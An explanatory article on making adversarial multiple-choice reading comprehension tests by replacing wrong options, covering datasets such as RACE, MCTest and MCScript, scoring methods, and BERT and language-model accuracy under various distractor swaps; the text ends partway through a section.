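# Adversarial multiple-choice reading tests made by swapping wrong options

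## Multiple-choice reading tests and the logic of swapping a wrong option

In a multiple-choice reading test, the reader gets a text, a question about it and a short list of answers, exactly one of which is right. Schools use these tests to examine pupils, and AI researchers use them to measure how well a computer model understands language. In *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) preferred this format to essays because anyone can mark it objectively and it can still require abilities such as causal reasoning.

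A high score is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because a model can often find the right answer through a surface cue, a feature such as length or a word shared with the text that tends to accompany right answers. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) calls such a correlation a shortcut, and defines an adversarial example as one whose design misleads models but not humans. Researchers have made such examples by altering the text, the question or the answer options. The method described here alters only the wrong options.

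### The parts of an item

Each exercise in a test is an item. It has a passage, which is the text the reader must use, a question, and a set of options. The correct option is the key and the wrong ones are distractors. Take this invented passage:

> Mara, a baker from Lund, took the early train to Oslo because her brother Nils was ill. She missed her connection in Gothenburg.

Three items on it might look like this:

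| Question | Key | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Mara travel to Oslo? | Because her brother was ill | To attend a wedding; To start a new job; To buy an oven |
| Where did Mara miss her connection? | Gothenburg | Stockholm; Copenhagen; Malmö |
| Who was ill? | Nils | Mara; Her father; The conductor |

A program that can only check whether an option's words occur in the passage would get the second question right, because Gothenburg is in the passage and the other three cities are not. If we replace Copenhagen with Oslo, which is also in the passage, the program must guess between two options. Someone who read the passage can still answer correctly, because the second sentence gives the answer. This replacement is an option swap, which changes one or more distractors but keeps the passage, question and key the same.

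Test writers have long known that distractors determine how much reading an item requires. Richardson and colleagues gave the example of a question asking for a dog's name, where only one of the four names appears in the story. They asked their writers to use words from the story in the distractors. For most of the collection, they also checked automatically that if the correct answer appeared in the story, at least two distractors did too.

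### Four datasets

Most experiments in later sections start from one of four collections of test items. The largest, *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), comes from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18 and has a middle school part and a harder high school part. MCTest consists of short stories that paid online workers wrote as if for a young child, with four questions per story. *MCScript* (Ostermann, Modi and colleagues, 2018) contains simple accounts of everyday activities such as planting a tree, and about 27% of its questions require common sense as well as the text. The passages in *DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) are dialogues from English exams for Chinese learners.

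The tests differ in the number of options per question, so they also differ in chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. BERT is a language model from Google. The last column below gives its accuracy after further training on items of the same kind, as reported in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2019).

| Dataset | Passages | Questions | Options | Chance level | BERT |
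|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 27,933 exam texts | 97,687 | 4 | 25% | 75.6% (middle school), 64.7% (high school) |
| MCTest | 660 children's stories | 2,640 | 4 | 25% | 74.7% (160 stories), 69.3% (500 stories) |
| MCScript | about 2,100 everyday stories | 13,939 | 2 | 50% | 87.7% |
| DREAM | 6,444 dialogues | 10,197 | 3 | 33.3% | 62.8% |

BERT scores highest on MCScript, at 37.7 points above chance. Its score on the smaller part of MCTest is lower, at 74.7%, but this is arguably the better result because it is 49.7 points above chance.

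The datasets also differ in how their original distractors were made. Teachers wrote those in RACE and DREAM. Where a DREAM question had more than two distractors, Sun and colleagues dropped the surplus at random. For MCScript, several workers each proposed a right and a wrong answer. Ostermann and colleagues then chose as key the right answer that shared the fewest words with the text, and as distractor the most common wrong answer. A model that looks for shared words therefore gets less help from an MCScript key than it might from a key in another dataset. Each MCScript item has only one distractor, so a single swap replaces all the wrong options.

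Model scores on the unaltered RACE test have risen close to the estimated ceiling. The best model that Lai and colleagues tried in 2017 scored 44.1%, while online workers scored 73.3%. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports about 91% for the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 90% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Lai and colleagues checked a sample of questions by hand and judged 94.5% to be unambiguous with a correct answer, which they took as the ceiling. By that estimate, roughly one RACE item in eighteen was faulty before anyone swapped an option.

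### Why change only the wrong options

Swapping a wrong option leaves the passage, the question and the correct answer unchanged, so a reader who chose the correct answer by understanding the passage should choose it again. If a model answers correctly before the swap but not after, its earlier success depended partly on which wrong options it was given.

A correct answer after the swap is weaker evidence about how a model chooses than a wrong answer is. A model that still chooses the correct answer after Oslo replaces Copenhagen is not simply looking for a city that occurs in the passage. But it may still rely on another cue that this swap didn't change, so researchers have tried several kinds of replacement.

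The best-known adversarial reading test changes the passage rather than the options. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) took paragraphs from Wikipedia and added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. The average F1 score of sixteen models, which measures word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. Their test gives the reader extra text and a misleading statement to reject, whereas an option swap leaves the passage unchanged and puts the tempting wrong answer among the options.

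Jia and Liang also set two requirements that carry over to options. A person must still judge the original answer correct, and the altered example must stay close to the one it came from. Changing only a distractor easily meets the second requirement, but the first needs checking because the new option may also be correct. For example, if someone replaces "To attend a wedding" with "To see Nils" in the first question about Mara, the original answer is still correct, but the new option is also a fair answer, and a model that picks it has made no mistake about the passage. A valid item must still have exactly one right answer after the swap. Some valid swaps demand closer reading than the original did, so a drop in accuracy has several possible causes.

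### How a model picks an option

What a swap can do to a model depends on whether the model sees the options one at a time or all together.

Fine-tuned encoder models, such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa after further training on a test's own training items, see them one at a time. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, describe the procedure. They join the passage, the question and one option into a single sequence, and do the same for each of the other options. The model encodes every sequence separately, and a final layer turns the result into a score:

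score(option) = f(passage, question, option)

The model chooses the option with the highest score. The formula scores each option independently, so swapping one option doesn't change the scores of the others. A new distractor can therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one only by outscoring the correct option. Suppose the correct answer is Gothenburg, and the model gives it 2.1, Copenhagen 0.9 and the other two cities less. If Oslo replaces Copenhagen and scores 1.7, the model still chooses Gothenburg. If Oslo scores 2.6, the model chooses Oslo.

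A swap can also raise accuracy. If Copenhagen had scored 2.4 in the original item, the model would have answered incorrectly, and removing Copenhagen might have corrected the answer. Over a whole test, the net drop in correct answers is the number of items lost minus the number gained, so a modest drop can hide many changes in both directions.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) distinguishes a "separate" from a "joint" approach to testing language models that generate text. In the separate approach, the experimenter attaches each option to the question in turn and computes the probability the model gives it as a continuation. The raw probability favours short and common phrases, so researchers usually correct for the option's length or for its probability without the question. In the joint approach, the prompt lists all the options with letters, as on an exam paper, and the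 model only has to produce a letter.

Neither scoring each option separately nor showing the options together in a lettered list is always more accurate. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, compared the two approaches on 500 middle school questions from RACE. OpenAI's Codex reached 67.0% at best with separate scoring and 89.2% with the lettered list. The older GPT-3 did worse with the list, dropping from 57.2% to 50.2%. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3's difficulty in matching letters to options. In one of their examples, it answered "A" whether A was pizza or French beans.

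Joint scoring also means that replacing one option can change how a language model ranks the others, because the new distractor is part of the prompt and any part of the prompt can affect the output. After Oslo replaces Copenhagen, for example, the model might switch its answer from Gothenburg to Malmö, which was already an option. That error would not be evidence that Oslo was tempting.

The best measurements of this effect come from classification tasks, not reading tests. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) asked models to assign a text to a category, then added one more category to the list. They measured how the odds between the right label and its strongest rival changed, using items where both had a substantial share of the probability. When the language model Qwen3.5-4B-Base was given all the options in one prompt,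 adding one typically shifted those odds by a factor of two to three. With Kev-4B, a model that scores each option independently, the odds moved by 1 to 3%. Jev, the commercial model that was their main subject, fell in between. Its odds moved by a factor of about 1.2 even when the added option was off-topic and took at most 0.1% of the probability.

Removing an option can have a similar effect. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which put survey questions to language models, gives the example of a question on how important family is. Removing the rarely chosen answer "not at all important" might lower "very important" from 84% to 75% and roughly double the share of "not very important". Reading items probably behave the same way to some degree, though answers should shift less when a passage settles them than when the question asks for an opinion.

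*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) documents a bias in language models toward particular option letters. Llama-30B, for example, chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. If an experimenter reshuffles the options while swapping one of them, the result mixes the effect of the new option with the effect of the letters. The experimenter should therefore keep the correct answer at the same letter or average the results over several orders.

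Drops in accuracy measured under the two kinds of scoring are not interchangeable either. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested the effect of compression rather than swaps, but they also had to measure a change in accuracy. On the same 2,000 questions, one model's accuracy after compression rose by 9.8 points with separate scoring and fell by 13.6 points with lettered options. All their models had fewer than two billion parameters, and larger models may be steadier. Still, a figure for the effect of a swap means little without the scoring method.

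### Three ways to state a drop

Suppose a model's accuracy on a four-option test falls from A = 80% to B = 50% after a swap. The chance level, c, is 25% with four options.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | A − B | 30 points |
| Relative drop | (A − B) / A | 37.5% |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | (A − B) / (A − c) | 54.5% |

All three figures describe the same event, but a reader who sees "a 37.5% drop" in one paper and "a 30-point drop" in another could easily mistake them for different results. Both papers by Si and colleagues report the relative drop next to the raw accuracies, so readers can easily work out the other two figures.

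The relative drop doesn't work well for comparing tests with different numbers of options. The same fall from 80% to 50% on MCScript, which has two options per question, would still be a drop of 30 points, or 37.5%. But random guessing also scores 50% there, so the model would have lost all of its above-chance accuracy. Lai and colleagues had the same problem when they ran a simple word-matching program on several datasets, so they compared its gains over random guessing instead of its raw scores.

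The third measure exceeds 100% when accuracy falls below chance, which means the model is favoring the new distractors over the key rather than just guessing. A weakness of this measure is that it treats all accuracy above chance as the result of reading the passage, even though models can beat chance without seeing it.

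## Using correct answers to other questions on the same passage

Most reading tests ask several questions about each passage, so the correct answer to one question can serve as a wrong option for another. Such an option, a same-passage answer, requires no new writing. The passage supports it, but it answers a different question.

### How to build the swap

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the keys of all the questions on one passage.
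2. For the question at hand, set aside its own key. Then remove any other key that contains it, paraphrases it or would also answer the question.
3. Draw replacements for the distractors from the keys that remain.
4. Present them with the original key, which keeps its letter.

The passage about Mara came with three questions, whose keys were "Because her brother was ill", "Gothenburg" and "Nils". Suppose there is a fourth question, "What is Mara's job?", with the key "Baker". The swap then changes one of the items as follows:

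| Where did Mara miss her connection? | Key | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | Gothenburg | Stockholm; Copenhagen; Malmö |
| After the swap | Gothenburg | Because her brother was ill; Nils; Baker |

According to the passage, Mara's brother was ill, but that can't be the answer to a question that begins with "where".

Most mistakes happen in step 2. For "Who was ill?", the pool contains "Because her brother was ill", which identifies the same person as the key, "Nils". A reader who picks it has understood the passage, so the option must be removed. The two answers share no words, so a program that only compares wording would miss this.

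The number of questions per passage also limits the method. In MCTest, each question has three other keys from the same story, just enough if step 2 removes none. RACE averages about 3.5 questions per passage, which leaves about 2.5 other keys to replace three distractors. DREAM averages only 1.6 questions per dialogue, so at least two in five dialogues have a single question and no other key to use. MCScript is the easiest to convert because it has more than six questions per text and only one distractor per question. When there are too few keys, the test maker must keep some original distractors or borrow from other passages, and either choice can bring back surface cues.

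### What the swap removes

After the swap, the passage supports every option, so a test-taker can no longer find the correct answer by checking which option appears in the passage. The swap also removes differences in how right and wrong answers sound. People who invent wrong answers may make them shorter, vaguer or more extreme than right ones, but here every wrong option is the correct answer to another question.

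This method can reduce accuracy on an options-only test, where the model sees neither passage nor question, to chance. Suppose a passage has four questions, and each offers the same four keys as options. The model then faces the same set of options four times. Unless their order affects its choice, it picks the same option each time and is right once, which gives the chance accuracy of 25%. Adding the passage doesn't help, because only the question differs from one item to the next.

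This balance is easy to upset. If step 2 removes one of the borrowed options from "Who was ill?" and leaves "The conductor" from the original item, a model can learn that "The conductor" is never right.

The counting does not limit how well a model can score when it sees the question and the options but not the passage. In the original item, such a model had to guess among four Scandinavian cities. After the swap, only one option is a place, so the model can pick the right answer from the word "where" in the question.

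### A controlled experiment with images

The closest controlled experiment used photographs instead of passages. In *Being Negative but Constructively*, Chao, Hu and Sha (2017) mainly used Visual7W, a set of 139,868 four-option questions about 47,300 images. The people who wrote its distractors saw the question and the right answer but not the image.

Chao and colleagues trained a small neural network that scores each option separately, and they varied how much of the item it received. With the options alone it reached 52.9%, more than twice the chance level. They traced much of this to how often each answer appeared in each role. The training items had 19,503 different keys, and each served as a key about 3.6 times. If the distractors had come from the same stock, each of these answers would also have appeared as a distractor about 10.7 times, but the actual average was 7.2. An option that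 had often been right before was therefore a good bet. The researchers wrote this as a rule:

P(correct) = k / (k + d/3)

Here k is the number of times the option was a key in training, d is the number of times it was a distractor, and 3 is the number of distractors per question. An answer with the average counts gets 3.6 / (3.6 + 2.4) = 0.60, whereas balanced use would give 0.50. An option that never occurred in training also gets 0.50. This rule picked the key 48.7% of the time without using the image or the question.

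From this analysis they derived three rules for distractors:

- **Neutrality:** a distractor should be as likely as the key to be a correct answer elsewhere in the test.
- **Question only unresolvable:** the distractors should be as plausible as the key to someone who has the question but not the image.
- **Image only unresolvable:** the distractors should be plausible to someone who has the image but not the question.

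Correct answers to other questions about the same image satisfy the neutrality and image rules but often break the question rule. Chao and colleagues point out that one distractor can rarely satisfy both the question rule and the image rule. If a photograph shows a train and the question is "What vehicle is pictured?", the only option that fits both the photograph and the question is the correct answer. Satisfying both rules is easier with a passage, because it may mention several places or people that would fit the question.

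To keep the items valid, they first deleted any candidate that contained the key or that the key contained, as with "daytime" and "during the daytime". They then kept only candidates that scored below 0.9 against the key on the Wu-Palmer score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close two words are in WordNet, a hierarchy of word senses. For longer answers, they matched each word in one answer with its closest counterpart in the other and multiplied the scores. They did this in both directions and took the larger product, so "a cute cat" scores 1 against "cat" and is removed.

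This filter is rough. "Lady" and "woman" score only 0.632, so they could end up as key and distractor in the same item, while "cat" and "dog" score 0.857. The filter also ignores the question, so it can't detect a second right answer that differs in meaning from the key. If a photograph shows sky and mountains in the distance, either could correctly answer a question about the background.

The table gives the network's accuracy on Visual7W in percent. For "similar questions", Chao and colleagues searched the whole dataset for similarly worded questions and used their correct answers as wrong options. The mixed set has seven options, made up of the correct answer, three of these wrong options, and three correct answers to other questions about the same image.

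| What the network received | Original distractors | Same-image answers | Answers to similar questions | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 17.7 |
| Image and options | 62.4 | 27.3 | 55.0 | 23.6 |
| Question and options | 58.2 | 84.1 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Image, question and options | 65.7 | 84.1 | 57.6 | 52.0 |
| Chance level | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |

With same-image answers, accuracy in the first two rows falls almost to chance, as the counting argument predicts. But accuracy from the question and options rises from 58.2% to 84.1%, and adding the image does not raise it further. This is probably because different questions about one photograph have different kinds of answer. If the question is "How many dogs are there?" and the options are "two", "brown", "in the park" and "a frisbee", only "two" fits the question, so the photograph is not needed. The swap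 therefore prevents the shortcut of checking which option is in the image, but introduces the shortcut of checking which option suits the question.

Answers to similar questions have the opposite weakness, because they suit the question but many are unrelated to the image. The image and options alone are therefore enough to answer 55.0% of the questions correctly.

Mixing the two kinds fixes much of this. Adding the question to the image and options gained only 3.3 points on the original items, compared with 28.4 on the mixed items. The gain from adding the image to the question and options also grew, from 7.5 points to 14.2. People still did well on the mixed items, scoring 84.1%.

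The same-image answers add little to this difficulty once the network has the question, though. Adding them to the answers to similar questions raises the number of options from four to seven, but lowers the network's accuracy without the image only from 40.7% to 37.8%. They mainly prevent a network from doing well while ignoring the question.

Chao and colleagues retrained the network for each set of options, using the same type of distractor in training and testing. The results therefore show which cues a network can learn from each set, but not how a network trained on the original distractors would score on the new ones. That network would not have had the same chance to learn that matching the option to the question was enough, so it might have scored well below 84.1%.

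In their results on COCOQA, another set of questions about images, a network that received only the options scored 70.3% with same-image distractors. When an image had too few other answers, the procedure filled the gap from the ten most frequent answers in the dataset. The score is probably high because a network can learn to recognise those ten answers.

Neutrality also depends on how often each key is drawn as a distractor. On Visual7W, the researchers added six random keys to each original set of four options, which put chance at 10%. Accuracy from the options alone was 39.6% when they drew every distinct key equally often, but 11.6% when they drew keys in proportion to their frequency. Accuracy from the question and options together was still 50.3%, so distractors can be neutral and still not suit the question.

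### Models that had not trained on the swapped options

Guo, Li and Haffari (2023), in *DeSIQ*, examined Social-IQ, a test about social situations in video clips. They trained T5-small, a small language model, on the answer options alone, and it scored 100%. They then replaced the wrong options in the test items with correct answers to other questions, without retraining the model. Its accuracy fell to 25.0%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The model had learned what correct answers look like in this dataset, which doesn't help when every option is a correct answer to some question.

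Guo and colleagues also built a training and test set whose wrong options are correct answers to other questions about the same video. They describe the swapped data as unbiased, partly because T5-small stayed near chance even when it had the question. The near-chance result holds only for a version of the model that encodes the question and the options separately. When the model could read them as one sequence, its accuracy rose from 29.2% with the options alone to 62.5% with the question. Adding the video's transcript raised it only to 65.2%. As with Visual7W, the model mostly learned to match an option to a question.

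The nearest test with recent models is also on video. de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering*, looked into IntentBench, a benchmark that takes 2,356 questions from the second version of Social-IQ. Its makers had tried to make those questions harder by replacing easy distractors. De Vries and colleagues discovered that the replacements were correct answers to other questions on the same video, and that 1,264 questions contained at least one. They undid the swaps and compared the two versions of those questions:

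| | Original distractors | With swapped distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with video and sound | 84.7% | 74.8% |
| HumanOmniV2, with video and sound | 88.1% | 75.9% |
| Questions that four language models all answered correctly without video or sound | 39.2% | 42.4% |

The two models that received the video lost 9.9 and 12.2 points. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the new options are tempting because they are true of the video. But language models could answer a slightly larger share of the questions from the text alone, probably because some of the new options don't make sense as answers. The image experiment showed the same pattern, but the changes here are smaller, partly because many of these questions kept some of their original distractors.

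Their figures also show why the comparison has to use the same questions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 64.5% on all 2,356 questions and 74.8% on those with a swap. The swapped questions were easier to begin with, and the swap made them harder for that model, but those two scores alone could suggest that swapping makes questions easier.

Some items became invalid. In one, the swapped-in option was identical to the key. In others, the key was "Yes" and a distractor began with "Yes" and then gave a reason. De Vries and colleagues removed 192 broken questions from the benchmark. Of these, 57 contained a swap, and the rest had faults from the original dataset.

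### Borrowing answers that suit the question

The main weakness of same-passage answers is that they may not suit the question, so a test maker can search beyond the passage for answers that do. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues developed a method for this, adversarial matching, in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018). They used it to build Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a set of 290,000 questions about scenes from films. Every wrong option is the correct answer to a question about another scene.

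The method gives a weight to each pairing of a question i with the correct answer to another question j:

W(i, j) = log P_rel(q_i, r_j) + λ log(1 − P_sim(r_i, r_j))

P_rel is a model's estimate of how relevant the borrowed answer r_j is to the question q_i. P_sim estimates the probability that the borrowed answer means the same as the key r_i. To calculate it, the researchers used an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, in both directions and took the higher score. The weight is high for an answer that suits the question but differs from the key, and λ sets how heavily similarity to the key counts.

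Here is how the formula would rank three candidates for the question of where Mara missed her connection. The probabilities are invented, and λ is 0.1, the value Zellers and colleagues used for answers.

| Candidate | P_rel | P_sim | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Gothenburg station | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.81 |
| At the airport in Malmö | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| Because her brother was ill | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.91 |

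The Malmö option ranks first. "At Gothenburg station" is more relevant but ranks below it because it means nearly the same as the key, and the same-passage answer ranks last because it doesn't fit the question. A larger λ would penalize similarity more, which makes the items easier for both people and machines. Zellers and colleagues chose λ by giving people sample questions and aiming for about 90% accuracy.

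An algorithm then assigns each answer to exactly one question so that the total weight is as high as possible. Three rounds of this give every question three distractors. Each answer appears once as a key and three times as a distractor, so without the question, an option has a 25% probability of being right. The algorithm swaps answers only within groups. For instance, answers with female pronouns form their own group, because otherwise a "she" in the question might give the key away. Different types of question, such as "who" and "what", also go into separate groups.

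BERT scored 27.6% on the resulting test when it saw only the options, close to chance. When it also saw the question, but not the image, it scored 53.8%. The best model with the image scored 63.8%. So matching removed the cues in the options themselves but left a strong link between the question and the correct answer. Zellers and colleagues suspect that the penalty for similarity contributes to this link. The penalty pushes the four options apart in meaning, so some suit the question better than others.

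They also state that the method needs no human validation. Khot, Clark and colleagues (2020) borrowed correct answers in a similar way in *QASC* but checked them, with discouraging results. QASC is a set of eight-option science questions without passages, so a model has to find the relevant facts in a collection of 17 million sentences.

Khot and colleagues took distractors from the questions least like the current one, to avoid picking a second correct answer. They compared the facts behind the questions rather than their wording, because two questions about the same fact often have similar answers. From the 300 most dissimilar questions, they kept answers whose length was within two words and 50% of the characters of the correct answer, so that a model couldn't use length as a cue. A BERT model then picked the roughly 30 most tempting candidates.

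For the development and test questions, three annotators marked every option they considered valid. The researchers deleted any distractor that at least one annotator had marked. They dropped the whole question if the annotators had marked more than four distractors or had not marked the key. This removed 20% of the development and test questions, and the remaining questions lost three or four distractors on average. Choosing dissimilar questions evidently does not prevent accidental right answers. The BERT step may have made them more common, because a model used to select tempting options will also favour correct ones.

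The final choice of distractors used two BERT models. Khot and colleagues ranked the candidates by how many of the two models preferred them to the key, and broke ties by the size of the difference in score. The table shows the accuracy of a BERT model that had help from their best search method:

| Options | Accuracy | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Four, as people wrote them | 86.4% | 25% |
| Eight, with random borrowed answers | 83.3% | 12.5% |
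| Eight, with borrowed answers that the models chose | 72.9% | 12.5% |

Using correct answers from other questions on the passage as wrong options hardly made the test harder by itself, even with twice as many options. Most of the added difficulty came from selecting the answers that already misled a model. Some of these are still poor distractors for a human reader. For example, one question asks what forms caverns by dissolving limestone, and one of its options is "At the peak of a mountain".

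### Same-passage answers in text

No published experiment, including work with language models from 2025 and 2026, appears to have added same-passage answers to an existing text-only test such as RACE and measured the change in accuracy. The figures from images and video can't replace that experiment. A current language model would probably reject "Because her brother was ill" as an answer to a "where" question without using the passage, so swapping in answers indiscriminately might well raise its score on RACE. However, several text datasets use answers about the same text as wrong options, and they give some idea of what to expect.

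In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) collected about 30 questions and answers for each of 1,567 books and film scripts. In one of their tasks, a model must rank all the answers for a story by how well they answer a given question, so every wrong candidate is an answer to another question about the same story. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the right answer in the ranking. A perfect model scores 1. With 30 candidates, a random order averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/30) / 30, or about 0.133.

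A model that saw only the question scored 0.202, and one that also read a summary of the story scored 0.259. So the question alone provided more than half of the second model's gain over random ranking. When the reading model used extracts of the full story instead, its best score was 0.179, lower than the question-only score. These models were weak by present standards, and Kočiský and colleagues did not compare the task with one that used ordinary distractors, but the question alone still helped in text too.

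*SocialIQA* (2019), a set of questions about short descriptions of social situations, reduces the mismatch by borrowing answers from a similar question. Workers were given the same description with a different but similar question, and wrote two correct answers to it. These "question-switching answers" became candidates for the wrong options of the original question. They were meant to relate closely to the text and have the style of right answers. Because the two questions are similar, the borrowed answers should also be more likely to suit the original question than the correct answer to a random question on the same passage. The similarity presumably also raises the risk of a second right answer. *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (2024) reuses the technique in a test of social intelligence for language models, alongside wrong answers that take the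 opposite standpoint from the correct one.

*STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) is a set of rules for writing reading questions, which the researchers applied to 30 articles from the Guardian. Every question has the same four kinds of option. One is the correct answer, and another is a plausible misreading of the lines that contain the answer. A third is about a different part of the passage, and a fourth is plausible in itself but has no support in the passage. People write the third option from scratch, and it may borrow keywords from that other part or state something true that doesn't answer the question.

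For example, one question asks about the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs. The correct answer is "Regulating international policy on drugs", and the wrong option, taken from elsewhere in the passage, is "Discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution". The passage mentions that constitution, and the phrase has the form of a purpose, so a reader can't rule it out from the question alone. The correct answer to another question would have this form only by chance.

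Because the roles are fixed, Berzak and colleagues could record what kind of mistake each reader made. They tested people online and in a laboratory, and compared them with RoBERTa. They also trained and tested a version of RoBERTa on the passages and options without the questions. The table shows how often the people and models chose each type of option, in percent.

| Reader | Key | Misreading of the relevant lines | Other part of the passage | No support in the passage |
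|---|---|---|---|---|
| People online | 80.7 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| People in the laboratory | 95.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| RoBERTa | 86.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa without the question | 68.8 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 2.4 |

People and RoBERTa made the same kinds of mistake in the same order of frequency. They most often chose options based on a misreading of the relevant lines, followed by options about another part of the passage. This suggests that, for a reader who has the whole item, a wrong claim about the relevant lines is harder to reject than an ordinary answer to another question on the passage, even when that answer suits the question being asked.

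Without the question, RoBERTa chose the option about another part of the passage more than four times as often, but how often it chose the unsupported option barely changed. It evidently needed the question to rule out an option based on the text. It still chose the correct answer 68.8% of the time, far above the 25% that the counting argument gives when all four options are correct answers to questions on the same passage. In STARC, only one distractor per question comes from elsewhere in the passage, so a model can often answer correctly by choosing the option that the text best supports.

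## Using sentences and phrases from the passage

A distractor can also be a sentence or phrase copied from the passage. This tests whether a model chooses an option because its words appear in the passage, regardless of what the option means. Exam writers often rephrase the right answer so that pupils can't find it by scanning the text, so a model that relies on matching words may choose a copied distractor instead.

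Suppose the passage about Mara has another question, "What went wrong on Mara's journey?" The table shows how many words of each option appear in the passage.

| Option | Role | Words that occur in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| She failed to catch her second train | Key | 4 of 7 |
| Her luggage was stolen | Original distractor | 2 of 4 |
| She lost her ticket | Original distractor | 2 of 4 |
| She forgot her passport | Original distractor | 2 of 4 |
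| Took the early train to Oslo | Copied distractor | 6 of 6 |

A program that picks the option with the largest share of words from the passage answers the original item correctly. If the copied phrase replaces one of the distractors, the program picks that phrase. Someone who understood the passage would not pick it, because taking the early train isn't what went wrong.

The program would also pick "Oslo the took to train early", because it counts words and ignores their order. A model that picks a readable phrase may have misunderstood it. Scrambled text helps rule out that explanation because it has no clear meaning to misunderstand.

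### Passage sentences in the distractors

Si and colleagues used both readable and scrambled text in their 2019 experiments on BERT. They trained the large version, which has 340 million parameters, on the original items of each dataset, then changed only the distractors in the test items.

One RACE item is about a factory worker called Mike and his wife Jenny. The question is why Jenny stays at home, and the key is "she doesn't have a job". The researchers took a random sentence from the passage, here one about Mike, and used it in three ways:

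| Swap | What "she likes cooking" becomes |
|---|---|
| Sentence appended | she likes cooking He is often very tired after a day's work. |
| Sentence appended, then all words shuffled | He . a often she work tired likes cooking is 's very day after |
| Shuffled sentence alone | 's work . is very He after a tired often day |

To make sure the shuffled text was unreadable, they divided the edit distance between the two versions by the length of the text. They reshuffled until this ratio passed a threshold, and it averaged above 0.65 on every dataset.

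Si and colleagues expected people to find the new items easy. Even the readable version contains the false statement from the original distractor. But a random sentence might answer the question. If "She missed her connection in Gothenburg" follows "Her luggage was stolen" in the item about Mara, the option is half right.

The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. MCScript2.0 is a later version of MCScript with more questions that require common sense.

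| Distractors | MCTest (160 stories) | MCTest (500 stories) | RACE (middle school) | RACE (high school) | MCScript | MCScript2.0 | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.7 | 69.3 | 75.6 | 64.7 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 62.8 |
| Sentence appended | 17.5 | 19.1 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 35.2 |
| Sentence appended, shuffled | 46.5 | 43.4 | 58.8 | 50.3 | 29.9 | 25.5 | 59.3 |
| Shuffled sentence alone | 37.1 | 36.7 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 30.6 |
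| Chance level | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

On MCTest, the readable sentence lowered scores the most, while on the other datasets the shuffled sentence alone did. Si and colleagues attribute the MCTest result to its small training sets of 280 and 1,200 questions, compared with more than 25,000 for middle school RACE. They argue that with so few examples, BERT relied mainly on exact matches between option and passage.

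Accuracy was higher on every dataset when the shuffled text included the words of the original distractor, by almost 29 points on DREAM. BERT had evidently learned to associate some of those words with wrong answers, and a distractor made only of passage words lacks them.

Si and colleagues conclude from the results as a whole that BERT can't detect correct word order or grammar. The RACE results fit this conclusion, because shuffling the words in the lengthened distractors changed accuracy by about a point or less. But on MCTest and DREAM, shuffling raised accuracy by 24 to 29 points, which conflicts with the conclusion because it means BERT was much better at rejecting the shuffled distractors. On the two MCScript datasets, shuffling lowered accuracy by about another 9 points.

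The researchers also trained BERT on passages with shuffled words, then tested it on the normal test items. It scored 86.5% on MCScript, 1.2 points less than after normal training, and 63.2% on middle school RACE, 12.4 points less. BERT could therefore learn nearly everything it needed for MCScript without seeing the passage words in order.

### Scores below chance

With the shuffled sentence as the only distractor, BERT answered 14.5% of the 2,797 MCScript questions correctly, or about 406. Random guessing would have yielded about 1,399 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 26.

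BERT chose the scrambled sentence over the correct answer 85.5% of the time. It could still tell the two options apart, since always taking the one it rejected would have scored almost as high as BERT did on the original test.

The difference between the RACE and MCScript results is larger than the scores suggest. A RACE key has to outscore three scrambled sentences, and it did so in 48.3% of the middle school items, so it must have outscored any one of them at least that often. The MCScript key had only one rival and outscored it just 14.5% of the time.

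The MCScript result is surprising because Ostermann and colleagues chose keys that shared few words with the text. But they compared each key only with other right answers. The keys may still have shared more words with the text than the distractors did, and BERT could have learned from that difference.

A score below chance doesn't show why the model picks the new options, though. Passage sentences are also much longer than most answers, so the model could be picking them for their length.

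### Adding the correct answer to each distractor

Si and colleagues repeated the three swaps using the key instead of the passage sentence. In the item about Jenny, "she likes cooking" becomes "she likes cooking she doesn't have a job". They considered this option wrong because its first half is false, but it is less clearly wrong than a shuffled sentence. The table again gives accuracy in percent.

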